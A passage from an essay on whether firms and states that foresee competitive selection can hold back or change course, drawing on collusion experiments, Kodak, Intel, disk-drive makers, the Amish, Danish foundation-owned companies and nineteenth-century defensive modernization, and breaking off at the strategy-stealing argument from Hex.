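In questionnaires after the game, most students knew that a player could gain by breaking collusion, but few could identify the best response to a given situation, so they were not working out the theory as they played. Still, collusion broke down in the last few periods before a change of partners, so they apparently understood that holding back was worthwhile only while they would keep playing with the same people. By losing money, they had learned to expect others to follow them, which is a limited kind of foresight. Their earlier convergence on the competitive outcome had required no foresight, and it turned out to be reversible.

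### Two firms, three firms, four

Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015) repeated the long game in a comment on the article, using groups of two and four. The price was 100 minus total output, and the unit cost was 1. Players kept the same rivals for all 1,200 periods, which should have made collusion easier. Three of the six pairs sustained collusion, and the other three settled near the best-response outcome.

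None of the six groups of four colluded permanently. Their output fell for about 600 periods, then leveled off above the best-response level. In the last 400 periods, profit averaged 222 per player, compared with 392 for best-responding and 613 for collusion. One group came close to collusion around period 800 but didn't stay there. Oechssler and colleagues concluded that "four remain many," even over a very long game. With only six groups of each size, the exact threshold is uncertain, but the groups of three in the earlier experiment fell in between.

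Matching works less well in larger groups. A player who cuts her output in a pair needs one other person to follow, and she can see at once whether he has. In a group of four, she needs three people to follow. If one of them holds out, he earns the most, so players who copy the top earner will copy him.

Patience was also easier in the experiments than it would be for real firms. The students played the 50 periods in which they competed hardest in a little over three minutes. Firms that adjusted their output once a month would need more than four years. In Friedman and colleagues' game, a player could never earn less than 10 points a period, so someone who cut output first could wait for the others to follow. A firm with debts might have failed before its rivals followed.

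## Can an owner who sees a threat change course, or refuse to?

In most models of competition, a firm can adopt a new strategy almost as soon as it decides to. Real firms have factories, staff and customers that suit the old strategy, so an owner may see a threat decades ahead and still be unable to escape it. Other owners could follow their rivals but would rather not. The two groups may look the same from outside because neither changes course, but only the owners who could have switched are showing restraint.

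### Why organizations are hard to change

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984) that competition makes organizations slow to change. Customers, lenders and investors prefer organizations that deliver consistent quality and can account for what they did. Organizations do this through routines, which are hard to alter. Those with stable routines therefore survive more often, and as the others fail, the typical survivor becomes harder to change. Hannan and Freeman called this *structural inertia*. This inertia is relative, so a bakery that needs five years to change its methods is inert only if its customers' tastes change faster than that.

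Trying to change is also dangerous. A baker who replaces her ovens may have to retrain her staff, which delays deliveries and upsets the cafés she supplies. Until she sorts this out, her bread is less reliable and the bakery resembles a new business, the kind that fails most often. An owner may see a threat clearly and still know very little about what her response will set off. In later mathematical versions of the theory, selection favors inertia more strongly when managers can foresee less of these consequences.

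If organizations rarely manage radical change, industries change mainly by selection, and foresight does little for established firms.

### Kodak's forecast

The standard example is Eastman Kodak, which dominated photographic film for most of the twentieth century. Steve Sasson, a Kodak engineer, built the first portable digital camera in 1975, but the company did not sell it. In the popular version of the story, complacent managers ignored digital photography until it ruined the company.

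Vinokurova and Kapoor (2022), in *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal*, give a different account, based on company documents and interviews with 27 Kodak decision-makers. Kodak shelved the camera because its pictures were poor, it would have cost too much, and managers doubted that customers wanted to look at photographs on a television. But by 1978 the company was forecasting that digital photography would replace film in the 2000s. This was about right, as sales of digital cameras caught up with those of film cameras in 2002.

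Kodak also acted on what it saw. From the early 1980s it spent a third of its research budget on digital technology. It built the first sensor with more than a million pixels in 1986 and sold a digital camera to professionals from 1991, for at least $20,000. Its first digital camera for consumers, which Apple sold from 1994 at $749, had only 40,000 buyers. Kodak expected its digital business to break even in 1997 but lost $440 million on it that year. It led the American digital camera market in 2004 and 2005 but filed for bankruptcy in 2012.

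Part of Kodak's trouble was that it knew photography would become digital but not when. In the 1980s most film cameras cost less than $50 and took sharper pictures than any electronic camera an ordinary family could buy. Digital photographs were also of little use to people until batteries, printers and home computers improved. George Fisher, Kodak's chief executive from 1993, said he had expected digital photography to arrive quickly and had to find an interim strategy when it didn't. Meanwhile, film remained so profitable that every new business looked disappointing by comparison.

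Kodak did switch to digital cameras, but the new market was also less profitable than film had been. Willy Shih, who ran Kodak's digital division from 1997, described the difference in *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline* in MIT Sloan Management Review. Making color film meant coating wide rolls of plastic with up to 24 precise layers of chemicals in the dark, and only two other companies could do it well enough to challenge Kodak seriously. A good engineer could assemble a digital camera from parts that anyone could buy. By 1999, when the world was buying a million digital cameras a year, so many companies were selling them that none could easily stay profitable, according to *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2025). Phones with cameras then took most of the market.

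Shih adds that managers avoided talking in public about the decline of film, in case they hastened it. If they had, shops might have given Kodak less shelf space, and photographers might have changed cameras sooner. Expectations play a similar role in Krugman's model, where workers move to an industry because they expect others to. Kodak's silence protected its profits but later made it look as if its managers hadn't seen the decline coming.

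Shih and the people whom Vinokurova and Kapoor interviewed have an interest in showing that Kodak's managers were not fools, but the forecasts and the research spending are on record. The conclusion that inertia had little to do with the failure is more doubtful. Vinokurova and Kapoor accept that Kodak hesitated over photocopiers in the 1970s, when it had an excellent machine but no national sales and service organization to compete with Xerox, which leased its copiers and charged by the copy. Kodak also judged each new business by the profits of film, which looks like a habit left over from past success, even though the company was trying many new things.

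It is also unclear whether Kodak's owners should have wanted to abandon film early. Doing so would have meant giving up billions of dollars in profits, and shareholders can invest in other companies. Kodak's employees, who numbered more than 145,000 in the 1980s, could not spread their risks so easily.

### Fujifilm and Polaroid

Fujifilm, Kodak's main rival, survived. It applied its skills in chemistry and coating to other products, including protective films for flat screens, skin-care creams and medicines. Kodak had tried much the same thing earlier, though people often contrast its blindness with Fujifilm's foresight. In 1988 Kodak paid $5.1 billion for a drug company, Sterling, hoping to find medicines among 500,000 compounds left over from its research on film. The purchase left Kodak with heavy debts, and between 1994 and 1996 it disposed of its drug and copier businesses and its large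 chemical subsidiary, partly to concentrate on photography. The two companies spent similar shares of their sales on research.

Foresight alone doesn't explain why Fujifilm survived. It may have chosen better businesses, paid less for them or been more patient, and it may have been lucky. With only two companies to compare, we can't tell which of these mattered most.

At Polaroid, which made instant cameras, the obstacle was more clearly what managers believed. *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia* (Tripsas and Gavetti, 2000) examines the company's response to digital imaging. Polaroid's engineers had a working prototype of a high-resolution digital camera in 1992, but the company did not release one until 1996. Senior managers had learned over decades that cameras make little money and film makes a great deal, and they struggled to see a business in a camera that used no film. Polaroid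 filed for bankruptcy in 2001. Its managers' foresight was knowledge of past results, as Campbell argued all foresight is, and those results came from a disappearing market.

### Intel's production rule

Intel is the usual example of an established company that changed course. It was the first to succeed with dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the chips that hold a computer's working data, and it saw itself as "the DRAM company" (Burgelman, 1991, *Intel Corporation (C) Strategy for the 1990's*). But about a dozen competitors had caught up by the end of the 1970s, according to the business website Commoncog. Intel's share of the DRAM market fell from more than 80 percent in 1974 to less than 4 percent in 1984.

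*Intel Corporation (A) The DRAM Decision* (Burgelman, 2005) shows Intel's top managers weighing whether to leave the memory chip business at the end of 1984, but they did not decide to leave until 1985. By then the company had moved most of its production to other products without a decision from them, because its rule was to give factory space to the products that earned the most per silicon wafer. These were increasingly microprocessors, the chips that do a computer's calculations. Andrew Grove, then Intel's president, later recalled asking what a new chief executive would do if the board threw out the old management. The answer was to get out of memory chips, so he and his colleague Gordon Moore did it themselves.

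The change was painful. Rumelt reports in *Intel's Fall From Grace* that Intel's earnings fell to one cent a share in 1985 and the company lost $173 million in 1986. He adds that the decision was easier because microprocessors were already profitable and growing.

Selection took place among Intel's products, so the company outlived its original business. The rule favored the most profitable product, which required an honest comparison of current profits but no foresight. It would not have saved Kodak, because film earned more than digital cameras until very late, and the rule would have kept Kodak's money in film.

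### When waiting pays

An established company may also find it more profitable to delay a new product that would *cannibalize*, or take sales from, its existing one. Suppose a company earns $5 million a year from an old disk drive. A new drive would earn $8 million a year before development costs, which are equivalent to $6 million a year, but it would cut the old drive's profit to $1 million. The company's total profit would fall from $5 million to $3 million, so it prefers to wait. A newcomer with no old drive to protect would make $2 million from the same product.

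Established firms delay a new product to avoid cannibalizing their own sales, but the threat of a newcomer leads them to launch sooner to preempt it. If that newcomer launches the new drive, the old company's profit falls to $1 million, so the old company does better to launch first and earn $3 million. The newcomer will then stay away, since half of the $8 million would not cover its costs.

Mitsuru Igami measured both effects among makers of hard disk drives, an industry that had changed its standard disk size several times. Established makers adopted a new size about two years later than newcomers on average, and only about half ever adopted it. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami 2013), a draft of the later article, concentrated on the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. Igami estimated the makers' profits and costs, then recalculated their decisions with one motive removed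 at a time, much as Schmidt-Dengler did for hospitals.

He measured delay as the share of newcomers that had adopted the new size minus the share of established makers that had, averaged over the first half of the period.

| Version of the model | Gap in adoption (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| As estimated | 10.3 |
| Without cannibalization | 5.3 |
| Without preemption | 16.5 |
| Without the established makers' cost advantage | 51.7 |

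To remove cannibalization, Igami simulated splitting each established maker into two independent firms, one for old drives and one for new. This roughly halved the gap between established makers and newcomers. The published version, *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami 2017), attributes at least 57 percent of the gap to cannibalization. Fear of being beaten to the new market made established makers move sooner, but still later than the newcomers.

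Established makers could adopt the new size for less than half of what newcomers spent to enter with it, so higher costs do not explain why they were slow. Igami suggests that much of what others have called inertia may be a reluctance to compete with one's own products. He warns that the costs are not quite comparable, because a newcomer's cost includes entering the industry, and newcomers may be better at the innovation itself.

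In this model, foresight first speeds up adoption and later discourages it. An established drive maker's chance of adopting the new size in a given year rose to 37 percent by 1988, as firms anticipated a boom in personal computers and tried to get in first. It then fell to 1 percent, because about a dozen firms were already making the new drives and a late entrant could expect too little profit to justify the cost.

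The model assumes that firms forecast the industry's development correctly, so it can show only that managers' delays are consistent with good foresight, not that managers looked ahead. Kodak's separate digital division, which Shih ran, resembled the independent firm in Igami's simulation. The division won a large market share, as the simulation would predict, but the share was worth little.

### How the Amish choose their technology

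The Amish, a Christian group in North America, are a well-known example of people who deliberately turned down profitable technology. They live among other farmers and tradespeople, so they can see what their neighbors' machines do.

Each Amish church district, of perhaps 20 to 40 families, decides for itself which technologies to accept. It has mostly unwritten rules, the *Ordnung*, which members reaffirm twice a year before communion. *The Riddle of Amish Culture* (1989), by the sociologist Donald Kraybill, explains that the Amish judge a machine by what it would do to family and community, and do not consider machines evil in themselves. Many districts forbid members to own cars, which would let them scatter, but allow them to hire a driver. Many keep telephones out of the house but permit one in a hut that several families share. A farmer may use a tractor's engine to power machinery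 at the barn while still plowing with horses.

Market demands can conflict with these rules. In the late 1960s, milk companies around Lancaster, Pennsylvania, insisted that farmers store milk in refrigerated tanks. The Amish there accepted the tanks but ran the coolers on diesel engines instead of grid electricity, and they refused Sunday collections. These compromises let them stay in business while keeping the restrictions that mattered most to them.

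The Amish population has grown despite competition. The Young Center at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania, which counts the Amish every year, estimated that there were about 178,000 in 2000 and 401,000 in 2024. Their numbers grew by about 3.4 percent a year, which doubles a population about every twenty years, while the population of the United States grew by less than 1 percent a year. Few outsiders join, but Amish couples commonly have five or more children, and about 85 percent of the children choose baptism into the church as young adults. At that rate, a couple with six children would have, on average, just over five who stay to replace the two parents.

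The Amish limit their income and productivity, but their strategy for population is close to growth-maximizing. The limits may even help their population grow. Charles Hurst and David McConnell's *An Amish Paradox* (2010), a study of the large settlement around Holmes County, Ohio, found that stricter groups kept more of their young people than the more permissive New Order Amish. Leaving is harder for a young person who finished school at fourteen and has never driven a car.

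Refusing to change can burden people who did not choose to refuse. Amish adults choose baptism, but Amish children do not choose to leave school after eighth grade. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court ruled that the state could not compel Amish parents to keep their children in school beyond that point. Justice William Douglas objected that the court should have asked the children. Baptized members who later leave may also lose contact with their families, since many communities shun them.

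The Amish also depend on others for protection. They refuse military service, and the American state defends their land and enforces their contracts. In 1965 Congress exempted self-employed Amish from Social Security, the public pension system, because they look after their own elderly. Their neighbors drive them to work and buy their produce and furniture. Tokugawa Japan, which tightly restricted contact with foreigners for more than two centuries, had no larger state to shelter it.

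These exemptions place little burden on other Americans because the Amish are little more than a tenth of 1 percent of the population. If they kept growing at the present rate, they would number about ten million in 95 years, and their neighbors might then care more about who pays for schools, pensions and defense.

### Companies that belong to foundations

A company can also arrange not to maximize growth, but only if nobody can buy out its owner. In Denmark, many large companies belong wholly or partly to *industrial foundations*. The founder irrevocably gives a controlling stake to a foundation, which has a charter and a board but no owners. The charter often requires the foundation to keep control. The brewer Carlsberg, the drug company Novo Nordisk and the shipping company Maersk all have such owners.

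*Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004), by Steen Thomsen and Caspar Rose, found that Danish listed companies with foundation owners performed no worse than others. Economists had reason to expect them to do badly, because nobody on a foundation's board gets richer when the company does well, and no rival investor can take over and replace lazy managers. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), by Thomsen and three colleagues, found that foundation-owned companies replace their managers less often, borrow less and survive longer.

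An owner who holds back by borrowing less may not lose much growth in the end. Suppose two companies each have $100 million of their own money and earn 10 percent on their assets in a good year and lose 10 percent in a bad one. One also borrows $100 million at 5 percent interest and invests it. It gains 15 percent on its own money in a good year and loses 25 percent in a bad one, while the cautious company gains or loses 10 percent. After three good years and one bad year, the borrower has grown by 14 percent and the cautious company by 20 percent.

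Founders usually give away companies that have already succeeded, so part of the difference in survival may come from the companies they choose. Foundation ownership also doesn't guarantee restraint. A charter may set profit and expansion as goals, and foundations typically fund research and charity from the company's dividends.

Where a charter does restrict growth, the restriction can do more harm when rivals expand. The Carlsberg Foundation's charter once required it to hold a majority of the brewer's shares, which limited how much money Carlsberg could raise by selling new shares while other brewers were merging into global companies. In 2007 the foundation changed its charter so that it could own as little as a quarter of the shares if it kept most of the votes. The next year, with the foundation still in control, Carlsberg and its Dutch rival Heineken bought the British brewer Scottish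 & Newcastle for £7.8 billion.

Novo Nordisk fared worse. It led the market for new weight-loss drugs until its American competitor Eli Lilly overtook it. In September 2025 it announced plans to cut about 9,000 jobs, and a month later seven directors, including the chairman, said they would step down after a disagreement with the foundation, which wanted a more thorough change of board. Foundation ownership protects a company from takeover but not from losing customers to rivals, and AI developers who pledge on their own to hold back are exposed to the same risk.

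## What did states do when they saw conquest coming?

A foundation can keep control of a company because courts enforce its charter, but no court could stop Britain, France or Russia from taking over a weaker state in the nineteenth century. Many governments saw that they might be next. Some adopted a stronger rival's weapons or institutions so that it could not conquer or dominate them, a response called *defensive modernization*. Several of these states survived, though often under different rulers.

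### The claim that states copy the strongest

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states have to look after themselves because no authority stands above them. Those that do it badly suffer, so rivals imitate the military innovations of the most capable state and grow alike. Waltz borrowed this reasoning from economics but noted that states die much less often than firms. His *neorealist* theory therefore has to rely mainly on governments changing their practices before they are conquered. The think tank Defense Priorities adds that copying a proven practice is cheaper than inventing one.

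Resende-Santos (2007), in *Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army*, extended neorealism to explain why Argentina, Brazil and Chile remodeled their armies on European ones. Chile brought in a German instructor in 1885, two years after defeating Peru, and its neighbor Argentina hired German instructors around 1900. Brazil turned to France after the First World War. These governments were wary of one another rather than of the countries they copied. They imitated whichever army seemed best, much as uncertain firms imitate those that seem successful in mimetic isomorphism.

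Taliaferro (2006), in *State building for future wars*, pointed out that states often copy late or unevenly. He argued that a government's response depends partly on its power to draw money and men from its own society. A threat gives a government a reason to want that power but does not supply it.

### Japan from 1853 to 1895

In the early nineteenth century Japan had about 260 domains, each with its own lord, army and taxes. The most powerful lord, the shogun, directly ruled only 15 percent of the country, and the emperor was a figurehead. When the shogun's government, or shogunate, learned of Britain's victories over China in the Opium War of 1839–42, it withdrew its standing order to fire on foreign ships. In 1853 an American squadron under Commodore Matthew Perry sailed into Edo (now Tokyo) Bay and demanded that Japan open up or risk war. The shogunate gave way, and over the next few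 years it signed treaties that opened ports, surrendered control of tariffs and exempted foreigners from Japanese courts.

Many samurai, the hereditary warriors, wanted to restore the emperor's power and expel the foreigners. The domains of Satsuma and Choshu, where this feeling was strong, soon learned that expulsion would mean fighting Western navies. British ships bombarded Satsuma's capital in 1863, and ships from four Western powers bombarded Choshu the next year. In 1868 the two domains and their allies overthrew the shogun in the name of the emperor Meiji. Once in power, they stopped calling for expulsion and copied the West, as the shogunate had already begun to do.

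Japan's Meiji leaders started by creating a single government. In 1871 they abolished the domains and replaced the lords with appointed governors, keeping about 10,000 troops at hand in case the lords resisted. They made this easier to accept by giving the lords a tenth of their old revenue as personal income and taking over the domains' debts. In 1873 they introduced conscription, so farmers' sons did the military service that had justified the samurai's privileges. In 1876 they converted the samurai's hereditary stipends, which had taken roughly a third of government revenue, into bonds, and they forbade samurai to wear swords.

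Peasants revolted against conscription, the new land tax and compulsory schooling. In some places they had heard rumors that the government was draining people's blood and sending it to foreigners down the telegraph wires. Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng, whose economic explanation appears below, stress that the government both crushed the revolts and made concessions. It executed ringleaders, cut the land tax from 3 to 2.5 percent of the land's value in 1877, and reduced compulsory schooling from eight years to three in 1880. The last big samurai rising, also in 1877, came from Satsuma itself. A largely conscript army defeated its leader, Saigo Takamori, who had helped to overthrow the shogun.

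Japan's leaders reformed the country because they feared it would become a colony. In 1894–95 Japan defeated China, took Taiwan as a colony and received a large indemnity.

### Why China changed less

China's leaders had seen the danger earlier and more closely. They lost the Opium War, ceded 600,000 square kilometers to Russia in 1858 to avoid fighting on two fronts, and lost another war to Britain and France in 1860. From 1861 a group of officials led the Self-Strengthening Movement, which built arsenals and shipyards, opened military academies and foreign-language schools, and later started steamship and telegraph companies. But the reforms were mostly limited to Western weapons and military technology, while Japan also changed its land ownership, schools and national transport.

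Conservative officials in China called the reformers traitors. Local people rioted against missionaries and distrusted railways and telegraphs, and the authorities dismantled the country's first working railway in 1877 amid local unrest. The imperial court feared the reformers, who were mainly powerful provincial officials, and tacitly encouraged their critics. In 1870 it sent the provincial leader Zeng Guofan to investigate a massacre of Christians, but did not back him when conservatives denounced him as an appeaser.

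Enthusiasm for reform grew in China after its defeat by Japan, and from 1901 the Qing court announced changes similar to Japan's. They included provincial assemblies, many of which declared independence after a mutiny in 1911. The dynasty fell the following year.

Historians have often explained the difference by saying that Japan's leaders were eager to learn from the West and China's were not. Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng (2018), in *Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence*, argue that this difference in attitude came partly from the size of the two countries. They model a country as a line with people spread evenly along it. Threats arrive at one or both ends and weaken as they move inland. A government's power is strongest at its base and fades with distance, and doubling that power costs four times as much.

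In their numerical example, Japan is 2 units long and China is 18. Each unit yields 10 in taxes, and every government has a fixed cost of 10. If Japan is divided into two halves, each half spends all its taxes on its fixed cost and has nothing left for defense. Each half first needs defense when the threats at the two ends reach a strength of 1.6, and it collapses at that point. A single government has 10 left over and can hold out until the threats reach 6.8, so Japan gains by uniting.

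In the model, China begins with one strong threat, of strength 20, at its northern end. A single government with an income of 180 spends about 44 to meet it. If a second threat appears at the other end and is barely too strong to ignore, that government has to project power along almost the entire line, which would cost about 618. Two governments, one at each end, could easily meet the threats with incomes of 90 each. Western ships therefore push China to divide, even though they push Japan to unite.

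In the model, a government can reform only if it has some power everywhere in its territory, because otherwise landlords, bandits and frightened villagers will block it. Japan's single government acquires that power while building its defenses, so it gains from reform however small the benefits turn out to be. China's two governments are strong near the frontiers and weak in the interior, so they would have to spend extra to gain that power. With the numbers in the example, reform is worthwhile for them if it triples incomes but not if it raises incomes by half. In 1870 nobody knew how much reform would raise incomes. Leaders with different forecasts could therefore agree on reform in Japan but would disagree about it in China.

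The model fits the broad outline of the two histories it was built to explain. The timing fits less well, because China's government first gave the provinces more money and military power in the 1850s to defeat the Taiping Rebellion, a huge internal revolt. Koyama and colleagues acknowledge that distrust between the Manchu court and the Han Chinese majority may also have played a part, and that Western institutions may have suited Japan better because it was about the size of the countries they came from. They add that Japan's leaders did not know in advance that reform would bring large rewards.

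### The Ottoman Empire and Egypt

The Ottoman Empire ruled much of the Middle East and the Balkans and had been losing wars to Russia since the 1760s. Sultan Selim III, who came to the throne in 1789, understood from these defeats that his army was out of date. In the 1790s he created a new force with European drill and weapons and its own treasury. By 1806 the force had about 23,000 men.

The main opponents were the Janissaries, the old infantry corps. Many were by then shopkeepers and craftsmen who drew military pay, and they saw the new army as their replacement. In 1807 fortress troops rebelled with support from Janissaries and some leading religious scholars. Selim disbanded his new army, but the rebels deposed him anyway, and his successor had him killed the next year.

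Mahmud II, who became sultan in 1808, learned from this and spent eighteen years winning over religious scholars and putting loyal men into key commands. When the Janissaries mutinied against another new army in 1826, his artillery fired on their barracks, and thousands of them died. This removed the obstacle to reform but also destroyed most of the existing army, and the empire lost a war with Russia within three years. In 1839 his son began the *Tanzimat*, or reorganization, with a decree that promised secure property, regular taxes and fair conscription to subjects of all religions. Reform continued for decades while provinces broke away and foreign debts mounted, and the empire lasted until 1922.

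Koyama and colleagues mention the Ottoman collapse as another example of a large state that struggled to reform under threat. The empire did struggle, but when it faced threats on several frontiers, its sultans concentrated power in the capital, while the model expects a large state to disperse it.

Egypt broke away from the Ottoman Empire by modernizing faster than the empire did. Muhammad Ali, an Ottoman officer, became its governor in 1805, a few years after a French invasion. He had to fear both another European landing and the sultan, who tried to replace him in 1806. His obstacle inside Egypt was the Mamluks, a military caste that had long dominated the country. In 1811 he invited their leaders to a ceremony in the Cairo citadel, where his soldiers killed them. He then took control of the land taxes, monopolized the trade in cotton and other crops, and conscripted peasants, whom French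 officers helped to train. Some peasants cut off fingers or blinded themselves in one eye to escape service.

Muhammad Ali of Egypt copied European armies well enough to worry the European powers, a risk that a state faces only if its imitation succeeds. By the 1830s he had more than 100,000 soldiers, who conquered Syria and twice routed the Ottoman sultan's army. Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia intervened, and in 1840–41 they made him give up Syria and cut his army to 18,000 men, though his family kept Egypt. His descendants borrowed heavily from European lenders, and Britain occupied the country in 1882.

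### Siam and Ethiopia

Siam, now Thailand, lay between British territory in Burma and French territory in Indochina. King Mongkut had watched Britain defeat both China and Burma, and in 1855 he accepted a treaty with Britain that limited his tariffs and exempted British subjects from his courts. His son Chulalongkorn, who reigned from 1868 to 1910, began by reforming finance and justice. This alarmed the older ministers and his cousin, a deputy king with his own troops, and a confrontation in 1874–75 made him slow down. He waited for the old ministers to die or retire and replaced many of them with his brothers. In the 1890s he began sending salaried officials to govern provinces that local lords had ruled, and in 1905 he introduced conscription.

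Siam kept its independence but lost much of its outlying territory. French gunboats forced their way up the river to Bangkok in 1893, and Siam gave up the lands east of the Mekong, most of present-day Laos. In 1896 Britain and France agreed to leave the central river valley alone, since each preferred a buffer to a border with the other. Chulalongkorn's reforms made Siam harder to take over, but they probably would not have been enough without this rivalry. Siam survived with fewer people than Korea or Vietnam, which Koyama and colleagues present as too small to save themselves.

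Ethiopia's first modernizing emperor, Tewodros II, tried in the 1850s and 1860s to replace regional lords with appointed officials and had European missionaries cast cannon for him. The lords rebelled. When he imprisoned Europeans and Britain sent an army to free them in 1868, hardly anyone fought for him, and he killed himself. Menelik II, who became emperor in 1889, left most of the lords in place and bought modern rifles and artillery from rival European suppliers, including Italy. In 1889 Italy signed a treaty with him, then claimed it made Ethiopia an Italian protectorate. Menelik rejected the claim and kept buying weapons. In 1896 the lords brought their own followers to Adwa, where an army of perhaps 100,000 destroyed an Italian force of fewer than 20,000.

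Menelik adopted European weapons but not the European form of army, which would have required him to do what had ruined Tewodros. This was enough to defeat Italy in 1896. When Italy invaded again in 1935, with aircraft and poison gas, Ethiopia's army was still only partly modern, and Italy occupied the country until 1941.

### What reform did to the reformers

Most of these cases are examples of switching if we count states, but they look more like selection if we count the people who ran them. The Japanese state saw the threat and changed its strategy, but in the process the shogun lost a civil war, the lords lost their domains, and the samurai lost their stipends and swords. Many of the men who carried this out were samurai who had fought to drive foreigners out of Japan, and they then brought in foreign advisers, uniforms and law codes.

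Elsewhere the change was bloodier or took longer. Ottoman and Egyptian rulers had to kill the Janissaries and the Mamluks, or at least break their power, before they could build the armies they wanted. China's imperial court created assemblies that later helped to overthrow the dynasty. Chulalongkorn's reforms kept his family in charge of Siam for a generation, but in 1932 army officers and officials, several of whom had studied in Europe, ended the absolute monarchy.

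Members of a ruling group who foresaw all this could reasonably oppose reform. For a Janissary with a shop and a pension, Russia was a distant threat, while the new army threatened his income immediately. His resistance weakened the empire, but the empire's survival would have done little for him if he lost everything he had. Reformers succeeded where they could buy off those who stood to lose, as Japan did with bonds and pensions, or overpower them.

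Goals could change even when the same people remained in charge. Japan's new leaders had wanted to protect a way of life and ended up protecting a state. Some of them no doubt came to prefer what they had built, so it is hard to say whether they had sacrificed their original goal or stopped wanting it.

### Sharman's challenge

Jason Sharman, a political scientist at Cambridge, doubts that military competition works as the theory claims. Historians use the term *military revolution* for the drilled musketeers, cannon, large armies and stronger states that developed in early modern Europe, and a familiar argument holds that it allowed Europeans to conquer other continents. In *Myths of military revolution*, Sharman argues that the revolution's defining features were absent from European expeditions to Asia, Africa and the Americas. Those expeditions were tiny and relied on ships, local allies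 and, in the Americas, disease.

Sharman's *Empires of the Weak* (2019) extends the criticism to both ways armies could converge, learning and selection. Governments may fail to learn what works, because wars are rare and have many causes, and early modern rulers often attributed victory to God. Selection requires badly adapted states to die often, and few did. Sharman adds that Europeans often found it easier to defeat opponents who copied their methods than those who fought irregular wars. On his account, armies grew alike by following a prestigious model, much like the firms DiMaggio and Powell described.

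A defender of the copying thesis can answer that Sharman's evidence is strongest for the centuries before 1800. Sharman accepts that the Industrial Revolution gave Europe a military advantage, and every reform described above came after that revolution began. Critics also think he understates earlier European strengths. In the 1790s, the British East India Company had more revenue than any Indian state, and its command of the sea helped it defeat the kingdom of Mysore, whose rulers had tried to build a navy.

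States also died more often in the nineteenth century than political scientists used to think. The standard list of states includes only 23 in 1820, because it counts only those where Britain and France had diplomats. *Before Colonization* (Butcher and Griffiths 2025) uses wider criteria and counts about 219, according to a review in the Asian Review of Books. By their count, the world had more states in 1825 than it has now, and most of those states fell to European colonial powers.

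But a high death rate shows selection for modern armies only if the states that copied them were more likely to survive. Tunisia built a European-style army and adopted a constitution in 1861, ran into debt, and became a French protectorate in 1881. Burma's King Mindon introduced telegraphs, steamships and salaried officials, and Britain annexed the rest of the country a few years after his death. The Merina kingdom in Madagascar had troops trained in British drill, and France annexed it in 1896. Anyone who studies only Japan, Siam and Ethiopia is learning only from survivors, a mistake Denrell warned of. Butcher and Griffiths also found that war led states to decentralize about as often as to centralize, which they attribute to the difficulty of moving people, goods and ideas at the time.

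Sharman's doubts about learning are more convincing about whole institutions than about weapons. Governments everywhere could see that rifles worked, and they bought them. They found it much harder to tell which parts of a European state had made it strong. Japan, for example, tried French, German and British models before settling on a mixture.

### Japan's retreat from the gun

Japan before it copied the West looks like the clearest case of a state opting out of an arms race. Portuguese traders brought matchlock muskets to the island of Tanegashima in 1543, and its lord bought two and ordered a swordsmith to copy them. Within a few decades, guns were deciding battles in Japan's civil wars.

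Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that the Japanese turned away from firearms for more than two hundred years after 1637. He said government orders for guns fell to fewer than 300 a year in the eighteenth century. Samurai had reason to dislike a weapon that let a farmer with little training kill a swordsman. Kirkus Reviews called the episode history's one successful attempt to turn back the clock. Perrin offered it as a model for controlling nuclear weapons.

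Historians of Japan largely reject the story. Enomoto, a researcher at Meiji University, reports that they found it inconsistent with the archives, which show that both warriors and peasants kept guns, although English-language writers still repeat it as fact. Samurai Archives, an online encyclopedia, cites estimates of 150,000 to 200,000 firearms in circulation at any one time. Peasants used many of them to scare off or kill animals that damaged their crops. A Dutch trader who visited in the early nineteenth century described an armed procession carrying many matchlocks with lit fuses.

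Under the shogunate, Japan kept its guns but stopped competing to make better ones. *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a Japanese government text, confirms that the shogunate restricted the making and owning of weapons. Gunsmiths continued to supply the shogunate, but Japanese guns changed little over two centuries in which European guns improved a great deal.

Japan could do so because of two conditions that few rivals share. The first was a single dominant ruler. The Tokugawa family won the civil wars by 1615 and then forced the other lords to spend much of their time and money in Edo and leave their families there as hostages. A lord who kept old weapons did not have to worry that his neighbor was secretly acquiring better ones, since the shogun would punish both for fighting. The victor imposed this restraint on the defeated, but it also suited the samurai. Hoya emphasizes in University of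 Tokyo lecture notes that the samurai were separated from the farmers, and this separation gave them a reason to keep commoners from becoming soldiers.

The other condition was isolation. The shogunate banned Japanese ships from traveling abroad and confined European trade to the Dutch at Nagasaki. These rules were fairly easy to enforce as long as no foreign power seriously tried to break in. For much the same reason, *A giant step back* (1979), a review in the Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, questioned whether a long peace in a closed country shows that people can control technology.

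Both conditions failed after 1853. Perry's steamships ended the isolation, and coastal domains strained their finances casting cannon and buying firearms to defend themselves. The shogun's hold on the lords then weakened. In 1865 Choshu bought about 7,000 modern rifles and muskets through a Scottish merchant in Nagasaki, with Satsuma acting as the official buyer to get around the shogun's ban. The next year Choshu used them to defeat the army the shogun sent against it.

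## Can an owner adopt the winning strategy and keep its own goals?

The goals of Japan's Meiji leaders seem to have changed along with their strategy, but the two can change separately. Suppose two shopkeepers both stay open until nine. One wants to own the biggest chain in the city, and the other hopes to pay for a free clinic one day. Their shops look the same from the street and may do so for decades.

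Rivals can converge on one strategy while still wanting different things. An owner who foresees selection could copy the growth-maximizing strategy to survive the competition, then pursue her own goals. Whether this works depends on how long she has to wait and whether the person who controls the money by then still shares those goals.

### Growing first and spending later

The name "strategy-stealing" comes from mathematics. In the board game Hex, two players take turns placing stones, and an extra stone never hurts its owner. Suppose the player who moves second had a method that always won. The first player could place a stone anywhere, then use the method herself as if she were moving second. Both players would be certain to win, which is impossible, so no such method exists.

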